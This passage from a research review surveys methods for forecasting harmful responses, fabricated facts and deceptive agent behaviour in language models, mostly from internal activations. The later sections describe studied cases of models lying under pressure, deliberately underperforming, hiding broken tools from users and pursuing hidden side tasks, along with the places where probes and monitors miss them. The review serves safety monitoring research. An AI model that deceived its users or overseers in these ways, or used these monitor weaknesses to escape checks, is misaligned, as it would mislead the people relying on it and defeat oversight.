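| Qwen3Guard, reading the start of the response | 61.5 | 55.1 |
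| ForeSight, tested on the other four datasets | 52.3 | 63.3 |
| Always giving the more common answer | about 40 | about 48 |

ForeSight lost 21 points on Llama and 13 on Qwen when the test prompts came from a dataset it had not been trained on. It did worst on Llama when trained on WildJailbreak and tested on the other datasets, scoring 42, which is about the score from always giving the same answer.

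Some of the scores within a dataset depend on very few harmful responses. Qwen3-8B refused so often that only nine of its responses to HarmEval, one of the five datasets, were unanimously judged harmful. The published scores imply that the test set contained one of these and 93 harmless responses. ForeSight and Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, both caught the harmful response, but ForeSight raised one false alarm and Llama Guard 3 raised nine. Those eight extra false alarms account for the whole gap between ForeSight's score of 83.1 and Llama Guard 3's 56.6.

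The comparison with text models is also weaker than it looks. Wang and colleagues say that Qwen3Guard and the other untrained text models read the prompt and the first ten tokens of the response. But the instructions printed in the paper tell these models that they will see only the start of the response, and that they should answer "harmless" if it is too short to judge. The one text classifier trained on the same labels also read only those ten tokens. A fair comparison would use a text classifier trained on the prompt as well, because the activation at the first token reflects the whole prompt. Some of ForeSight's errors were false alarms on risky requests that led to a safe or evasive answer, which suggests that it relies on the prompt.

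Wang and colleagues also tried acting on the forecast. When the first token looked risky, they sampled other first tokens and continued from one with a low score. Of 25 HarmEval prompts that had led Llama to give harmful responses, they found a low-risk first token for 21, and 17 of the final responses were safe. They didn't compare this with resampling the first token at random, so it isn't clear how much of the success is due to the forecast.

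### During the reasoning

A reasoning model may write hundreds or thousands of tokens before it starts its answer, which gives a monitor more time. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025) tests whether activations during the reasoning predict a harmful answer. It uses open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters that often comply with harmful requests, because training on mathematics and science weakened their earlier safety training.

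The researchers gave the models harmful prompts from three safety benchmarks, cut the reasoning off after each sentence in turn, and had the model answer from there. An automated judge labelled each answer safe or unsafe. The probe's input was the last layer's activation at the end of each sentence, compressed to 50 numbers.

With the complete reasoning available, the probe did better than the text-based monitors for s1.1-7B, the main model:

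| Benchmark | Probe | Best text-based monitor | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject | 69.1 | 52.1 | 27.0 |
| SORRY-Bench | 71.1 | 52.0 | 24.4 |
| HarmBench | 73.7 | 65.0 | 33.1 |

These are F1 scores for the safe answers, which were usually the minority. They don't show how many harmful answers the probe would catch at a given false-alarm rate.

The text monitors in the table were classifiers and GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model. In a smaller test with 60 examples, the probe also beat the larger GPT-4.1 and seven graduate students. The students who had studied 100 labelled examples did worse than those who hadn't, apparently because they relied on irrelevant cues such as the length of the reasoning. The reasoning often misled readers, for example when the model noted that a request was illegal and then fulfilled it.

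On two other models, a text classifier that scored each paragraph of the reasoning matched or beat the probe on a second measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, which covers all thresholds. Language models much stronger than GPT-4.1 have also appeared since 2025, and they may read the reasoning better.

Chan and colleagues tested early forecasts by varying how many sentences the probe had seen and how many remained. After 30 to 40 sentences, the probe predicted the answer 50 sentences ahead with an F1 of about 50 to 60. After at most five sentences, its F1 for distant answers was between 35 and 40.

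Chan and colleagues trained some of these probes to predict the model's answer a set number of sentences ahead. They trained others only on complete reasoning, so these estimated what the model would answer if it stopped reasoning at that point. The second kind predicted later answers better. The researchers infer that the model often decides early whether to comply or refuse and then sticks to that decision, which would explain why a probe that detects the current decision can also forecast the later answer.

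The probe's F1 score rose steadily as it saw more of the reasoning, from about 50 at the start to between 75 and 80 at the end. Chan and colleagues judge that a reliable forecast needs about half of the reasoning. With 4,000 tokens of reasoning at 50 tokens a second, the halfway point comes 40 seconds before the answer, long enough for a second model to check the text. With 500 tokens, it comes 5 seconds before. The forecast gives this lead time only if users can't see the reasoning, which often contains harmful material too.

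A single probe score may also discard useful information. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabaszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) apply a probe at every token and treat the scores as a trajectory. A second classifier makes its prediction from features of that trajectory. When a model went on to give a safe answer, the estimated probability of harm dropped clearly as the model moved from reading the prompt to reasoning about it.

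*Monitoring the Internal Monologue* tested 112 combinations of training and test data. In the 34 where the ordinary probe scored below 70, trajectory features added 21.7 points on average. This suggests that trajectories help most on unfamiliar data, but selecting cases where the ordinary probe did badly favours any alternative. If the classifier needs the trajectory of the complete reasoning, it can't make a forecast until just before the answer begins.

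### While the model writes the answer

During the answer, a monitor can update its forecast at every token. Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, borrow a method from robotics that asks which present states lead to a crash later. In their system, BRT-Align, the "crash" is offensive text. An existing classifier, trained on tweets, gives the text so far a probability c of being offensive, and the safety score is

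ℓ = 0.5 − c

A score of zero or below counts as a failure. The value function V is the lowest safety score from the current token to the end of the response:

V(t) = min(ℓ(t), ℓ(t + 1), …, ℓ(T))

Here T is the last token. In an invented five-token response, the fourth token is an insult:

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness c | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Safety score ℓ | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
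| Value V | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.1 |

The safety score becomes negative only at the insult, but V is negative from the first token. Nobody can compute V while the model is still writing, because it depends on later tokens. Karnik and Bansal therefore train a small neural network to estimate V from the activation at layer 20. They start from the end of each stored response, where V equals ℓ, and work backwards:

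V(t) = (1 − γ) × ℓ(t) + γ × min(ℓ(t), V(t + 1))

If γ were 1, this would give the exact minimum. They set it to 0.99, so with each step back V moves 1% of the way towards the current safety score. Suppose the safety score is 0.4 until an insult lowers it to −0.3. V is then negative for the 55 tokens before the insult and positive earlier. The choice of γ determines how far ahead of harmful text the network is trained to output a negative V. De Negri and colleagues similarly chose how far ahead to predict a loop by making their labels turn positive 256 tokens before it.

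They also trained a simpler version, which gives every token the safety score of the finished response. On Llama 2, the two versions performed as follows:

| | Offensive responses caught | Safe responses passed |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive training | 98.5% | 75.0% |
| Final score only | 96.0% | 84.0% |

Llama 2 gave offensive responses to about 14% of the test prompts from BeaverTails, one of the datasets in the study. Of 1,000 responses to these prompts, about 141 would be offensive. The recursive version would catch 139 of them and raise about 215 false alarms, so 39% of its alarms would be correct. The simpler version would catch 135 and raise about 138 false alarms. The recursive version might still be preferable if its alarms came early enough to justify the extra interruptions.

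Karnik and Bansal say that the method anticipates harmful text 7 to 10 tokens in advance. The table behind this claim gives the average position of the first flag in responses correctly predicted to be offensive, which ranges from token 7.4 to token 12.3 across the five models. A first flag at token 10 is 10 tokens early if the offensive text starts at token 20, but 5 tokens late if it starts at token 5. The study doesn't record where the offensive text starts, so the table can't show whether the flags came early or late.

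The 7 to 10 tokens also don't match the difference between the two versions, since the recursive one flagged responses about 3 to 17 tokens sooner, depending on the model. A monitor can also easily get an earlier first flag by raising more alarms, and one that flagged every response at its first token would have the best possible first-flag position.

Karnik and Bansal could measure the lead time with data they already have. Their classifier scores the text after every token, so the onset could be defined as the first token at which ℓ falls to zero or below. Subtracting the position of the first flag from the onset would give the lead time for each response, and flags on safe responses would show how often a random alarm would do as well. In one of their examples, the monitor raises a flag before an insult at the end of an anecdote, but one example doesn't establish the average lead time.

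They also used the value function to change the response, by nudging the activation towards a higher V whenever the estimate was low. Depending on the model, 54 to 85% of the prompts that had led to offensive responses now led to safe ones. But they scored the results with the same tweet classifier they had used to train the value function, and some of the new text made little sense, such as a question about how it would feel to be "in the shoes of a 5000mm snowstorm".

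BRT-Align reads the activation at the last token the model wrote, but the signal may be clearer elsewhere. In a chat model's text, a short header marks where the assistant's turn begins. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell et al., 2025) inserts this header again in the middle of a response and reads the activation there. Linear probes on the inserted header classified validation text as harmful or harmless with more than 99.5% accuracy, consistently better than probes on the last written token. This is probably because safety training teaches models to decide at this header whether to refuse. The header is inserted on a side branch, so the visible text doesn't change, and processing it takes one short extra computation.

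This is evidence about detection, because the failure had begun long before the check. In the main test, Zhang and colleagues started the model's response with up to 2,500 tokens of harmful text, and the probe flagged nearly all of it. In plots of Llama-3.1-8B's activations, harmful and harmless cases overlapped right after the prompt and separated as the response grew, so the header may be much less informative when an early warning is still possible. A developer could test this by inserting the header at several points before the labelled start of harmful text.

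Kavumba and colleagues also forecast harm from partial responses, but their monitor reads only the text. Unlike Karnik and Bansal, they compare its alarms with a marked point, though they count an alarm as on time if it comes by the end of the first unsafe sentence. By this rule, BRT-Align's first flags, at around token 10, could count as on time in many responses without being early.

### Predicting harm and predicting its timing

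The probes of Ashok and May and of Wang and colleagues each make one forecast at a fixed point, so they predict whether a response will be harmful but not when the harm will start. Chan and colleagues measure the distance from the current sentence to the end of the reasoning. Their probe's forecast comes before the answer, but the length of the reasoning determines how long before, and the probe predicts only what the answer will be. BRT-Align updates its forecast at every token and so could predict timing, but the published results show only that it identifies offensive responses. Kavumba and colleagues come closest to testing timing, although their rule also accepts alarms raised after the harm has begun.

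A yes-or-no forecast at the start of a response doesn't indicate when harm will begin, but it is enough when the harm begins in the first sentence, as it did in most of the responses that Kavumba and colleagues used.

The timing of a warning matters more when the harm comes late, as in a long story that turns abusive near the end. A warning at the prompt would mean refusing a mostly harmless story or checking every token of it. To show that a monitor can warn shortly before the harm starts, researchers would need responses in which the harm starts late and its starting point is marked. They would then have to compare how often the monitor flags tokens just before that point with how often it flags earlier ones, as De Negri and colleagues did for repetition loops.

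## Forecasting fabricated statements

In the bridge example, the activations at the end of the prompt may show that the model has little information about the subject. At "was", they may show that an invented name is about to begin, and from "Harold" onwards that one has begun. A monitor can warn the operator well in advance by detecting an unfamiliar question, but it can't yet identify which words will be false. It can identify them by detecting the invented name, but only after the model has written them. Researchers have studied both kinds of detection much more than prediction just before the name.

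### Questions the model can't answer

Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested whether activations at the last token of a question predict a wrong answer. For each of six open models, they averaged the activations for trivia questions the model got right (μ₁) and for those it got wrong (μ₀). The score of a new question is its position along the line between these averages:

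score = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖, where w = μ₁ − μ₀

Here h is the new activation, μ is the midpoint between the two averages and ‖w‖ is the length of w. A low score predicts a wrong answer. The baseline was a classifier that used only a text embedding of the question (a list of numbers representing its meaning), not the model's activations. Both methods learned only from trivia questions. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the six models.

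| Test questions | Probe | Text classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Countries of cities | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| School mathematics problems | 0.56 | 0.57 |

The text classifier was slightly better than the probe on trivia, so an operator with labelled examples of the expected questions might not need activations. The probe did better on new factual topics, where the classifier could no longer use what it had learned about which kinds of trivia the model gets wrong. Neither method predicted errors well on the mathematics problems, perhaps because those errors depend on steps the model has not yet taken.

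The probe seems to measure confidence. When a model replied that it didn't know, the question usually had a very low score. Some wrong answers with high scores were near misses, such as 1892 instead of 1882 for the writer A. A. Milne's birth year. A prompt-only monitor is likely to miss false numbers of this kind, because the model has learned something about the person.

These labels came from one answer per question at temperature 0, which can misstate the risk when the software samples at random. Suppose a model gives the right name in 40 of 100 answers and spreads the other 60 over many wrong names. The most probable answer is right, so the question counts as safe, although most users would get a wrong name. Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026), in *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, instead sampled ten answers to each question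 and trained their probe on the share that were wrong. The probe also learns how much weight to give each token of the prompt. They compared it with probes that read the activations after the answer. These are AUROCs averaged over five models, using the best post-answer probe for each model:

| Test questions | Prompt only | After the answer |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (short answers) | 0.78 | 0.83 |
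| Natural Questions (short answers) | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| HotpotQA (answers that combine several facts) | 0.65 | 0.72 |

For short answers, most of what a probe could detect was available before the model wrote anything. Probes could detect a smaller share that early when the model had to combine facts. On HotpotQA, question length alone predicted one model's errors slightly better than the prompt-only probe did.

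The study didn't include a trained text classifier, and stronger baselines can remove most of a probe's advantage. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), activations improved the prediction of correctness by at most about 3 percentage points over features of the prompt, such as the question's category, and made it 2.5 points worse for obscure subjects. These differences were within the variation between test runs. The paper's explanation is that correctness depends on the world as well as the model, so the model need not represent it. But the model itself determines whether it refuses or invents an answer, so its late activations must encode that. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.881 for predicting whether a program will pass its tests, but its baseline, which scored 0.657, used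 only the length of the prompt.

### Just before the invented words

To forecast a fabrication within a response, a monitor has to detect more than the question's difficulty. One way to test this is to compare responses to the same question that end in different answers. Kirin trained a probe on activations from the first 48 tokens of reasoning, before the model had stated an answer, to predict which option the model would choose. On 155 wrong responses, the probe picked the correct option 70% of the time and the model's actual choice only 17% of the time. When two responses to one question ended in different options, the probe matched each response to its own option 54% of the time, which is no better than chance. The probe had apparently learned to identify the correct answer rather than predict what a particular response would say.

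The evidence is better for a signal one token ahead. Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, measured the model's uncertainty at each token of the RAGTruth responses using entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. Entropy separated the first token of a fabrication from faithful tokens with an AUROC close to 0.8. For later tokens in the same fabrication, the AUROC was only slightly above 0.5, possibly because the first token makes the rest easier to predict, as when a model that has written "Harold" is quite sure of "Finch".

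Snel and Oh describe this as detection, but the software computes the entropy for "Harold" before picking the name, so the entropy gives a warning one token ahead. The signal may not be specific to fabrication, though. The comparison was with all faithful tokens, many of which are easy to predict, and the start of a true name may be almost as uncertain as the start of a false one. A fairer test would compare the first tokens of invented names with those of real ones.

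Such a monitor would also raise many false alarms, because so few tokens begin a fabrication. In one test set from *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026), 57 of 11,914 tokens began a fabrication and 11,241 were faithful. A monitor that caught 80% of those 57 and wrongly flagged 1% of the faithful tokens would raise about 46 correct alarms and 112 false ones. A monitor with an AUROC of 0.8 would perform much worse.

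*Look Before You Leap* (2026) tries to intervene while the model is choosing its next token, by letting an internal signal influence the choice. This approach therefore needs no lead time. The signal comes from a group of layers that is most active when the model recalls facts. It is high for names and numbers, close to zero for words such as "the", and spikes more often at fabricated tokens than at others.

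Probes that forecast fabrication from the activation just before the answer token need to be tested on responses that the model wrote itself. If an evaluator feeds the model a ready-made answer, that activation can already contain the answer's text, so the probe only appears to predict the answer. Hussain and Kantarcioglu found this problem with one of their own detectors.

None of these experiments shows a warning many tokens before a particular false statement. For repetition loops, De Negri and colleagues found that warnings typically came more than 100 tokens before the loop on two of three models.

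### How quickly a monitor can detect the onset

Itkin gives the clearest treatment of timing, using change-point detection theory, which engineers developed to quickly detect faults in processes such as production lines. Here, a response is a sequence of measurements x₁, x₂ and so on, one set per token. The measurements follow a distribution p₀, typical of faithful text, until fabrication begins, and a different distribution p₁ from then on. The detector has to raise an alarm soon after the change while keeping false alarms rare.

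If both distributions are known, the best rule for long run lengths is CUSUM, the running total introduced earlier for reasoning loops. Here each token adds the logarithm of how much more likely its measurements are under p₁ than under p₀:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + ln(p₁(xₜ) / p₀(xₜ)))

With an alarm threshold of 4.6 and invented evidence values, the bridge answer might look like this:

| Token | Evidence | Running total |
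|---|---|---|
| Its (7) | −1.0 | 0 |
| designer (8) | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| was (9) | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| Harold (10) | +2.0 | 2.2 |
| Finch (11) | +1.5 | 3.7 |
| , (12) | −0.5 | 3.2 |
| who (13) | +0.4 | 3.6 |
| also (14) | +0.4 | 4.0 |
| built (15) | +1.0 | 5.0 |

The alarm comes at token 15, five tokens after the onset.

The theory also limits how fast any detector can be. Let γ be the average run length, and let D be the average evidence that one fabricated token provides, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between p₁ and p₀. For large γ,

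average delay ≥ ln(γ) / D

Itkin estimated D at about 3.5 for the measurements used. With one false alarm per 100 faithful tokens, the bound is ln(100) / 3.5, or about 1.3 tokens. Another method put D at about 2.8, which raises the bound to 1.6 tokens.

This limit applies to detection and doesn't rule out early warning. Under the model's assumptions, measurements before the onset look like those from any other faithful text, so they give no basis for a forecast. If activations did change a few tokens before an invented name, that assumption would be false and a monitor could raise its alarm before the onset.

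Itkin compared several detectors on 943 responses containing fabrications, at the same rate of one false alarm per 100 faithful tokens:

| Detector | Average delay when it caught the onset | Onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, token by token | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Decision trees, token by token | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
| Recurrent network | 13.4 tokens | 30% |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 24% |

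A recurrent network carries information forward from earlier tokens, and Itkin shows that it can act as a CUSUM that has learned its own evidence values. The delays in the table exclude misses. Counting each miss as all the tokens remaining in the response brings the average delay to the 56 to 66 tokens mentioned earlier. The decision trees, at 40%, are an exception to Itkin's statement that every detector caught under a third of the onsets.

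Most of the improvement over the linear classifier came from scoring individual tokens better. Switching to decision trees cut the detection delay by 12.9 tokens, and adding CUSUM to them cut it by another 4.5. The recurrent network's memory made no clear further difference. The best detector still took about nine times as long as the lower bound, mainly because its score captured only 0.78 of the estimated 3.5 units of evidence per token. Recalibrating the score did not help, and neither did adding measurements of whether repeated answers agreed.

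Itkin's measurements are text statistics, token probabilities, and scores for whether the source document supports the response, none of which come from the activations of the model that wrote the text. Itkin suggests internal-state probes as one possible source of better evidence. The document-support scores may make the detectors look faster than they would be in use. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection*, which appears to describe the system behind these measurements, computes those scores for whole sentences. If Itkin did the same, the score for "Harold" would depend on words the model had not yet written.

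The scoring also gives no credit for forecasting, because Itkin counts an alarm before the onset as a miss and gives it the maximum delay. This probably explains why, oddly, allowing fewer false alarms raised the share of onsets caught by the recurrent network with CUSUM, from 19% at one per 50 tokens to 32% at one per 200. With a stricter threshold, fewer responses have an early alarm that prevents a later detection from counting. If false alarms were independent and averaged one per 100 tokens, 45% of responses with an onset at token 61 would have an alarm before it. Some of the "missed" onsets may therefore have had an early alarm. The comparison with healthy responses described earlier would show whether any of those alarms were real warnings.

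### Flagging invented names as the model writes them

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues trained probes on activations to flag invented names, dates and citations in long answers. They had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for each item and label it as supported or not. A human checker agreed with 84% of 50 sampled labels. In passages with planted errors, Claude found 81% of the errors but also flagged 16% of the unchanged items.

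Training combined two goals. The first was to give every token in an invented item a high score and every other token a low one. The second used only the highest score within each item, because the error may be in a single token, such as the final "02" in "born in 2002". Training gradually shifted from the first goal to the second.

On a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, these probes did much better than measures of uncertainty:

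| Method | AUROC | Invented items caught at a 10% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the next token | 0.71 | 30% |
| Disagreement in meaning among repeated answers | 0.71 | 39% |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 65% |
| Probe with adapters | 0.90 | 72% |

The false-alarm rate is per item, so a long answer with 20 real names and dates would trigger two false alarms on average.

These results concern detection only. The test uses the highest score within an item, so an alarm at "Finch" counts the same as one at "Harold". The training also labels the words just before an invented name as healthy, which teaches the probe to keep its score low where an early warning would have to come. A developer who wants a forecast could start the positive labels a few tokens earlier, as De Negri and colleagues did for loops.

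Obeso and colleagues also applied probes to text that a different model had written. The AUROC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of its value on the model's own text. When a model only reads text, its internal states contain no plan for what comes next, so the probes must depend largely on how plausible the model rates the words already written. This is useful for checking facts but gives little reason to expect that the probes can predict a fabrication before it is written.

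Activations can add little when a baseline built from the output already performs well. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* combined activations with such a baseline. For identifiers that might not exist, this raised the AUROC by only 0.002 to 0.004, because the baseline's AUROC was already close to 1. For multiple-choice questions, the gain was 0.03 to 0.06.

Badu (2026), in *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)*, looks at how the activation changes from one layer to the next. For each pair of neighbouring layers, the method computes

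δ = 1 − cos(angle between the two activations)

This value is 0 if the activations point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. A small network combines these values with the activations themselves and with changes since the previous token. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the network's AUROC was 0.755, compared with 0.661 for a probe on a single layer and 0.748 for a separate language model that checks the finished text.

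Badu presents the method as an "early-warning monitor", but its score crosses the alarm threshold about 1.2 tokens from the start of the error. In Badu's example, "The capital of France is Zurich", the score spikes near "Zurich". An alarm just after the error begins is fast detection. Badu counts an average of 18.4 later tokens that the model doesn't have to generate, which saves computation and avoids further false text. The 1.2-token figure can't be compared with Itkin's bound of 1.3, because Badu doesn't report how often the monitor would interrupt faithful text at that threshold. The monitor also caught only 68% of the invented items.

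In a long chain of reasoning, a model may correct an error or carry it through many steps. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) therefore estimates after each step whether the reasoning so far has gone wrong. It separately scores how well a monitor tracks the start of an error and the recovery from it. It found that monitors with good overall scores did not necessarily behave sensibly at these transitions.

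### Short lead times and short buffers

A single name or number can make a statement false. The words "He was born in" can precede a true year or a false one, and the model may not determine which until it generates the last digits. With random sampling, chance may decide the year, so a monitor can detect only the risk of a false statement beforehand, such as when the model is about to give a date for someone it has little information about.

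Most fabrications are short, so briefly holding back the text can often stop them from reaching the reader without a forecast. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* reports that about 51% of fabrications in RAGTruth are at most five tokens long and 91% are at most 20. If a monitor flags a fabrication by its last token, holding back 20 tokens would keep 91% of the flagged ones from the reader entirely. At 50 tokens a second, this delays the text by 0.4 seconds. The monitor could also score the whole name instead of having to decide at "Harold".

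The operator then has to decide what to do with the flagged text. Obeso and colleagues tried stopping the answer and replacing it with "I don't know". Without monitoring, the Llama model answered about 80% of short factual questions, and fewer than 30% of those answers were right. Stopping risky answers raised that share, but meaningfully reducing fabrications meant losing about half of the correct answers.

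In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) had the model reconsider its claims instead. One probe located each factual claim and another estimated whether the model had made it up. The model then kept, withdrew or corrected each flagged claim. The researchers trained a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model to do this well, using further probes to reward good corrections. With the best of 32 attempts at each correction, the complete system reduced fabrications by 58%. Of this reduction, 10 points came from the trained model making up less in the first place and 13 from fixing the flagged claims. The other 35 came from inserting the corrections into the response while the model was still writing it, which made the rest of the response more accurate.

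In the responses that Snel and Oh studied, almost half of the fabrications (3,378 of 6,857) followed another in the same response. Detecting one fabrication can therefore warn of the next. A monitor that caught the first too late to stop it could still give the operator a chance to prevent the others.

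## Forecasting deception and harmful actions by agents

The claim about the invented designer is false regardless of what the model represents about the bridge. Deception is harder to label because it also depends on what the model takes to be true and on its goal. When the sales assistant tells a customer that the frame is sound, it is lying if its instructions mention the crack, but making an honest mistake if nothing it has read mentions one.

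### What counts as a lie

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* argues that researchers have too few examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Models rarely deceive spontaneously, so researchers build many test sets by instructing or pressuring a model to lie. A model that lies on instruction may only be role-playing, and a probe trained on such cases may detect role-playing rather than deception.

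*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) looks for "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false, and so avoids the question of intent. It accepts three kinds of evidence that the model holds a belief. The context may state the fact, for example in a tool's output. The model may give the true answer once the evaluator removes whatever was pushing it to say something else. Or the model may have needed to learn the fact to do well in training.

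This makes labelling easier but leaves out statements that mislead without being false. For example, an assistant asked about the frame could praise the new paint instead without knowingly saying anything false. Probes that depend on a conflict between what a model represents and how it behaves could also miss a model that doesn't represent its harmful behaviour as harmful (Haralambiev, 2026).

### Probes trained on instructed lies

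Much of the recent work builds on *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025). *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* describes and reuses their design. The developer presents a true statement as the model's response, once after an instruction to pretend to be honest and once after an instruction to pretend to be deceptive. The developer then trains a linear probe to tell which instruction preceded the statement. The original probe reached AUROCs above 0.96 on tests where models concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety evaluations. It also flagged some completely honest responses, and later work found that such probes often flag fiction and role-play.

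A high score on instructed lies is hard to interpret, because the instruction and the lie usually occur together. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives a formula for how often the label "the instruction was deceptive" matches the label "the model lied", when both instructions are equally common:

agreement = ½ × [(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

d_honest and d_deceptive are the shares of trials in which the model lies under the honest and deceptive instructions. If these are 2% and 98%, the labels for instruction and lying agree in 98% of trials, and a probe that detects only the instruction would look like an excellent lie detector. At 100% agreement, the test could not distinguish this probe from one that detects lying, so the evaluator needs trials in which the model disobeys the instruction.

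*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* tested the standard probe on ten sets of deceptive and honest responses by Gemma 2 9B. It also trained probes on instructions matched to particular kinds of deception, such as concealment or lying under pressure. Four of the sets show how much the AUROC varied:

| Test set | Standard probe | Best matched probe |
|---|---|---|
| A game in which the model is told to lie | 0.984 | 0.985 |
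| Disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Deliberate underperformance | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Lies about known facts under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 |

An AUROC of 0.374 means honest answers usually scored higher than lies. The matched figures are also too favourable, because the researchers tried every probe on each test set and reported the best. When they used separate examples to choose one probe, the average over all ten sets rose only from 0.689 to 0.721. Probes trained on examples from the test set's own source reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations therefore separate lies from honest answers well, but a probe trained on one kind of lie may miss another. The wording of the instructions explained 71% of the variation between probes, and the choice of layer only 3%.

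*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on one kind of true and false statement, such as definitions or facts about fiction, worked well on other kinds. But they scored about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model dropped its earlier answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. A probe trained on all the kinds did well on each of them. Training a language model can also make its internal states harder to read.

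Some of these probes may depend on text that a reader could also use. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested probes for deliberate underperformance, sycophancy and bias after removing text that revealed the behaviour, such as system prompts and written reasoning. The probes' AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points out of 100.

Hollinsworth and colleagues provide the best evidence that a probe can detect a lie the text does not reveal. They trained probes on 163,016 conversations, nearly all of them written by other models or assembled from existing datasets. They then tested a probe on two models that denied having the same hidden goal. One had been trained to have the goal, so its denials were lies, while the other's were true. With the reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, yet the probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995. It flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest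 denials. If 1 denial in 1,000 were a lie, only about 3% of the denials it flagged would be lies.

None of these results show whether a probe can flag a lie before the model tells it. De Negri and colleagues point out that researchers usually score such probes on how well they classify whole responses or similar units. Hollinsworth and colleagues ask the model a follow-up question, such as whether it answered truthfully, and compare the probe's scores for "Yes" and "No".

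They applied the same method to agents that had an ordinary task and, in some runs, were also instructed to carry out a hidden side task. On SHADE-Arena, a set of such scenarios, their probe's AUROC was 0.987, against 0.977 for the best text monitor that saw only the agent's actions. The text monitors did not receive the agent's system prompt or reasoning, so they may have had less information than the probe. The test also treats every step before the side task begins as healthy, so an alarm even one step early counts as an error. The 0.987 therefore measures how well the probe detects a side task that has begun, rather than how well it forecasts one.

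### Deception that nobody asked for

An agent works in steps, each made up of some reasoning, a tool call and the tool's result. The natural moment to check its activations is just before the software executes the call.

Li and colleagues come closest to forecasting deception. They gave Qwen3-14B tasks that it could not complete properly, for example because a tool was broken or a file was missing. The agent could report the problem or hide it, and nobody told it to deceive. The detector used only activations from before the step that revealed the agent's choice. Honest and deceptive runs met the same kinds of obstacle, so the detector could not tell them apart just by recognising an obstacle.

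The researchers averaged the activations over each step and then over all the steps so far. They trained a small network to compare the result with stored averages from honest and deceptive runs:

score = distance to the honest runs − distance to the deceptive runs

A higher score means the new run looks more like the deceptive ones. On 500 test runs, half of them deceptive, the AUROC was 0.894. It was 0.904 with the last seven steps before the decisive one removed.

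The second figure looks like a forecast at least seven steps ahead, but it may come from a different set of runs. Only runs with at least eight steps before the decisive one have any activations left after this cut. Longer runs mostly came from two of the five kinds of task, and these may be easier to predict.

Li and colleagues also applied their detectors from the start of each run. The average AUROC was 0.512 after one step and 0.800 after ten. The agent has already read its task by the first step, so the low initial score suggests that the detectors don't simply recognise tempting tasks. However, the researchers had trained the detectors on averages over longer stretches and did not retrain them, which could also explain the low score.

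The training and test runs came from the same five kinds of task, so the result may not carry over to other kinds. An operator would also need to know how often the monitor interrupts honest runs when it checks every step.

When the detector flagged a run, the researchers shifted the activations towards the honest average. This turned 56% of the selected deceptive runs honest, which suggests that these internal states affect behaviour. But *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) found that a signal useful for detecting deception does not necessarily control it.

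### Predicting an unethical step from harmless ones

*PreAct-Bench* tests forecasts of a wider range of bad actions. It contains 1,000 records of 5 to 10 steps, in areas such as academia, law and cybersecurity. GPT-5-mini wrote the records in pairs that show the same task done ethically and unethically. As in the admissions example, a monitor reads only the steps before the first openly unethical one.

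The probe in this test is a linear classifier on the layer 22 activations of Llama-3.3-70B. Llama did not write the records or take the actions, so its activations can't contain the acting model's plan. The result measures how well a probe on one model can classify text from another.

The table gives F1 scores for the unethical records, averaged over the five areas:

| Monitor | All steps before the unethical one | First 40% of those steps |
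|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 0.91 | not tested |
| GPT-5-mini, which wrote the records | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.84 | 0.26 |
| Llama probe | 0.77 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B, the best of three safety classifiers | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Always answering "unethical" | 0.67 | 0.67 |

With all the harmless steps available, the probe beats the constant answer by 0.11 and gives one step of warning. With only the first 40% of those steps, it flags at most about 5% of the unethical records. The activations may still contain an early signal, because the early scores could rank the records correctly but fall below the threshold. An AUROC for the shortened records would show whether the ranking is correct.

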